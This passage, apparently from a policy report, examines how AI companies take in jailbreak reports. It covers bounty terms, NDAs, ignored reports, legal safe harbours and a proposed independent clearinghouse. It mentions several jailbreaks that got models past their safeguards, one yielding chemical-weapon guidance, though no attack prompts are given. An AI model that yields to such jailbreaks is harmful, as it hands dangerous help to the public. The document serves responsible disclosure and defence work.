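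Anthropic pays selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as unusually open. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty, but gives an email address for reporting them.

Google announced a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the bounty did not cover jailbreaks, though Google still encouraged people to report them. Google prefers users to report them inside the product. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks.

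| Channel | In scope | Who may report | Payment | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA | Unclear |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing | Allowed |
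| Anthropic email address | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None promised | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's in-product reports | Harmful or illegal answers | Any user | None | No terms reported | No terms reported |
| SpaceXAI email address | Problems with the model | Anyone | None promised | No terms reported | No terms reported |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional find can now earn more than three times the jailbreak reward. This may be because jailbreaks are easier to find.

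Anthropic gives people who find hacking-related jailbreaks more freedom than people who find biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure. The government had just suspended Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports. But biological answers are also more dangerous if leaked. In addition, at least one round of the bounty, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested unreleased classifiers. These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret, but they don't explain why a researcher should need permission to mention a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

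Anthropic also holds other companies to deadlines it does not accept for itself. When it finds flaws in other people's software, it usually waits a set time before publishing them. In November it shortened that wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic publishes then. These deadlines generally do not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Under its general bug bounty, a finder must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone that a flaw exists, however long that takes.

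A finder who sets a deadline for publication, as Project Zero does, might lose legal protection. Anthropic promises not to sue people who report flaws in good faith, but only if their reports are unconditional and contain no threats. It could treat the deadline as a condition.

### Reports that got no useful answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. The report contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

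Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and warns that completing the form does not guarantee action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, so a finder has no way to explain the method that produced it.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) records similar difficulties. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May. They received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak to the company. The same day, 20 May, they also filled in OpenAI's content-report form and sent two reports through Gemini's in-product tool. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings to the teams responsible.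 The researchers mention no reply from Google.

Anthropic's bug bounty terms of 7 May directed jailbreak reports to a mailbox for model bugs, rather than the user-safety address given in a 2024 Anthropic post. The researchers could easily have missed this mailbox because it appeared in the terms of a programme that excludes jailbreaks.

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The forms they surveyed required between four and 20 answers, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have sometimes had to contact staff they knew to get attention for a finding, which most people who find flaws can't do.

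These are only a few cases, all described by the people who made the reports. A developer may have fixed a weakness without replying, but a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the developer did so or never read the email.

The simple test set out earlier gives a rough idea of how much an acknowledgement matters. Suppose that q is a quarter, and that the developer would block a published jailbreak in one week and a privately reported one in two, provided someone read the report. Take the harm from one week of full publicity as one unit. Publishing at once causes one unit of harm. Reporting privately leads to half a unit if the developer acts on the report, and two units if nobody reads it and the finder publishes after four weeks. Reporting privately is therefore better only if the chance that the developer acts is above two thirds.

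If the developer promises to acknowledge every report within a week, the finder can treat a week of silence as a refusal and publish then. This reduces the loss from an ignored report from two units to 1.25, so private reporting is better if the chance that the developer will act is above one third. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its general bug bounty within three working days, but that programme excludes jailbreaks.

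The numbers are invented. A developer's failure to answer an email does not justify publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons. The finder could instead tell a government, or warn the public that the safeguards fail but not reveal how to bypass them.

### Why developers exclude jailbreaks and ask for secrecy

Developers exclude jailbreaks from most bounties partly because many jailbreaks are trivial. OpenAI does not want to pay for prompts that make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them.

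Google objects that jailbreaks need long-term work. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which it replaced in October 2025, also excluded harmful uses, such as finding flaws in open-source software, that were already possible with other tools. Anthropic used much the same argument in June to play down Amazon's jailbreak.

Cost is probably another reason. A software maker that pays for a flaw usually has to fix it only once, but a model may have hundreds of jailbreaks, and a finder can turn one method into many prompts. A developer that paid for each could spend a great deal without making the model much safer. OpenAI limits the expense by reserving its full reward for a universal jailbreak that passes a fixed test.

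These are reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, but a developer could still accept reports without paying, as Anthropic does for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. However, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has pointed out that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Some finders can also earn money through private contests. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. A contest is probably less useful to someone who finds a jailbreak outside it and wants to tell the developer.

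Developers have a better case for keeping the details secret, because a report on a biological jailbreak may contain both a working prompt and a dangerous answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover both, but with exceptions that allow researchers to warn governments and other developers and to publish a summary later.

Users of the forum Hacker News also objected that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One user had relevant expertise but thought that signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away. But the objection is reasonable, because OpenAI decides both whether a jailbreak counts and whether the finder may ask anyone else's opinion.

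### Legal risks for finders and developers

Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking a model for things its terms of service forbid. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre says some people keep flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution.

These terms also affect which models researchers test. Maple and colleagues left hosted proprietary models out of their benchmark, partly because the terms of service may prohibit such attacks and partly to keep control of their prompts. The developers of those models are the ones who could act on the results fastest.

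A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow certain rules. Anthropic offers one in its general bug bounty, but Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. It is also unclear whether the promise protects people who report jailbreaks, since the programme excludes jailbreaks. The promise covers only legal action by Anthropic, so a researcher could still lose an account or be prosecuted.

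Legislators could give researchers firmer protection. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the disclosure group Disclose.io found that none of the ten US state bills on advanced AI it examined had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers but may still affect researchers. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A cautious developer might respond by suspending anyone whose requests look like an attack.

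Developers may have legal worries of their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer might then prefer not to acknowledge a report. As evidence that liability worries developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism.

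The testimony suggests that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any developer ignored reports because of it. Ignoring a report could weaken a developer's position in court, since the finder keeps a copy and can show that the company was warned. Fear of liability better explains why a developer might not invite reports.

### Setting terms and standardising reports

Some researchers pay for their own work and set their own terms for disclosure, including when to publish. Transluce, an independent evaluator, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it treats universal jailbreaks much like software vulnerabilities. It tells the developer before publishing but keeps its freedom to publish research on flaws. Maple and colleagues gave developers 14 days' notice of their benchmark. But this is possible only for people who have not signed an NDA and can risk a dispute with a developer.

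Others have tried to change the developers' terms. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) called for a disclosure process designed for AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a fuller plan by 34 researchers. People who found flaws would use a standard report. Developers would adopt ready-made legal protections for good-faith research and pay bounties for flaws. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw.

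Under this plan, developers would pay the bounties and decide whether to adopt the legal protections. The centre would also need funding, and if developers provided it, the centre might find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 allows some of the freedoms the researchers wanted, but it pays nothing and covers only one kind of jailbreak.

In July 2026, Longpre, Zhu and others released FLARE-AI, a free website for filing a standard report of an AI flaw. The finder first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and then sees only the questions that apply. Developers had told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the exact model version and how the user accessed it, while most existing forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI collects such details but requires only six answers. The finder then chooses who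 receives the report.

Someone who finds a weakness in an AI system can report it to CERT/CC. The report enters the same system as software reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Experts at CERT/CC and a related AI security team review it and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it worthwhile. They can also publish a notice with a standard identification number.

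FLARE-AI does not pay finders. CERT/CC, whose parent institute the US government funds, has its staff review reports and decide whether to take them up, but the developer still decides whether to fix the weakness. At the launch, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

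In April 2025, CERT/CC published a notice that covered a jailbreak called "Inception". If this is the jailbreak that still worked on Claude long afterwards, even a public notice from a well-known coordinator did not lead to a lasting fix.

### Sharing between developers

A developer that receives a report could also warn its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do this, even when their models could plausibly share the same flaw. But they may do so privately. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it to share jailbreaks and data that helps train safeguards.

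The member companies fund the Forum, and each decides what to pass on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. If members use it well, the agreement could be the fastest way to protect several models, because safety teams could exchange prompts and training examples directly.

Sharing can begin only after one member has taken a report seriously. A developer may also see little benefit in helping a rival or admitting that its safeguards failed. Developers outside the Forum would get no warning, and the finder could not check whether anyone had received one.

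### An independent clearinghouse

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept jailbreak reports all year. It would check finders' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, finders could publish their work with credit and receive a reward. The organisation would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

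The participating developers would fund the rewards, but the proposal does not settle who would pay the staff. The clearinghouse would grade severity and coordinate the embargo, so a developer could no longer make those decisions alone. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has an interest in the proposal because it does this kind of testing and might win work from the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse is still a proposal. Carnegie Mellon University mentions recent federal initiatives that call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and CNAS wants government agencies to do much of the same work. A government body could count on public money and might more easily make developers cooperate. But finders who fear prosecution may be less willing to report to it, and June's export controls gave developers a reason to worry about what officials would do with a report.

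Developers that now exclude jailbreaks from their programmes might also refuse to join the clearinghouse. It could still accept reports about their models and count those reports in its figures, so a company could not keep its record from the public by refusing to join. Finders would probably need legal protection first, because a developer that had not joined would have made them no promises.

Security would be a serious problem because the clearinghouse would have working jailbreaks for many models, and a leak could do more harm than any single finder's post. The clearinghouse could delete harmful answers once specialists had graded them, but it would have to keep the prompts to retest each new version of a model.

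The clearinghouse would also need the right to publish basic facts about a jailbreak without the developer's consent. If the companies that funded it could veto publication, a developer could keep a weakness hidden by doing nothing, as software makers did before Bugtraq.
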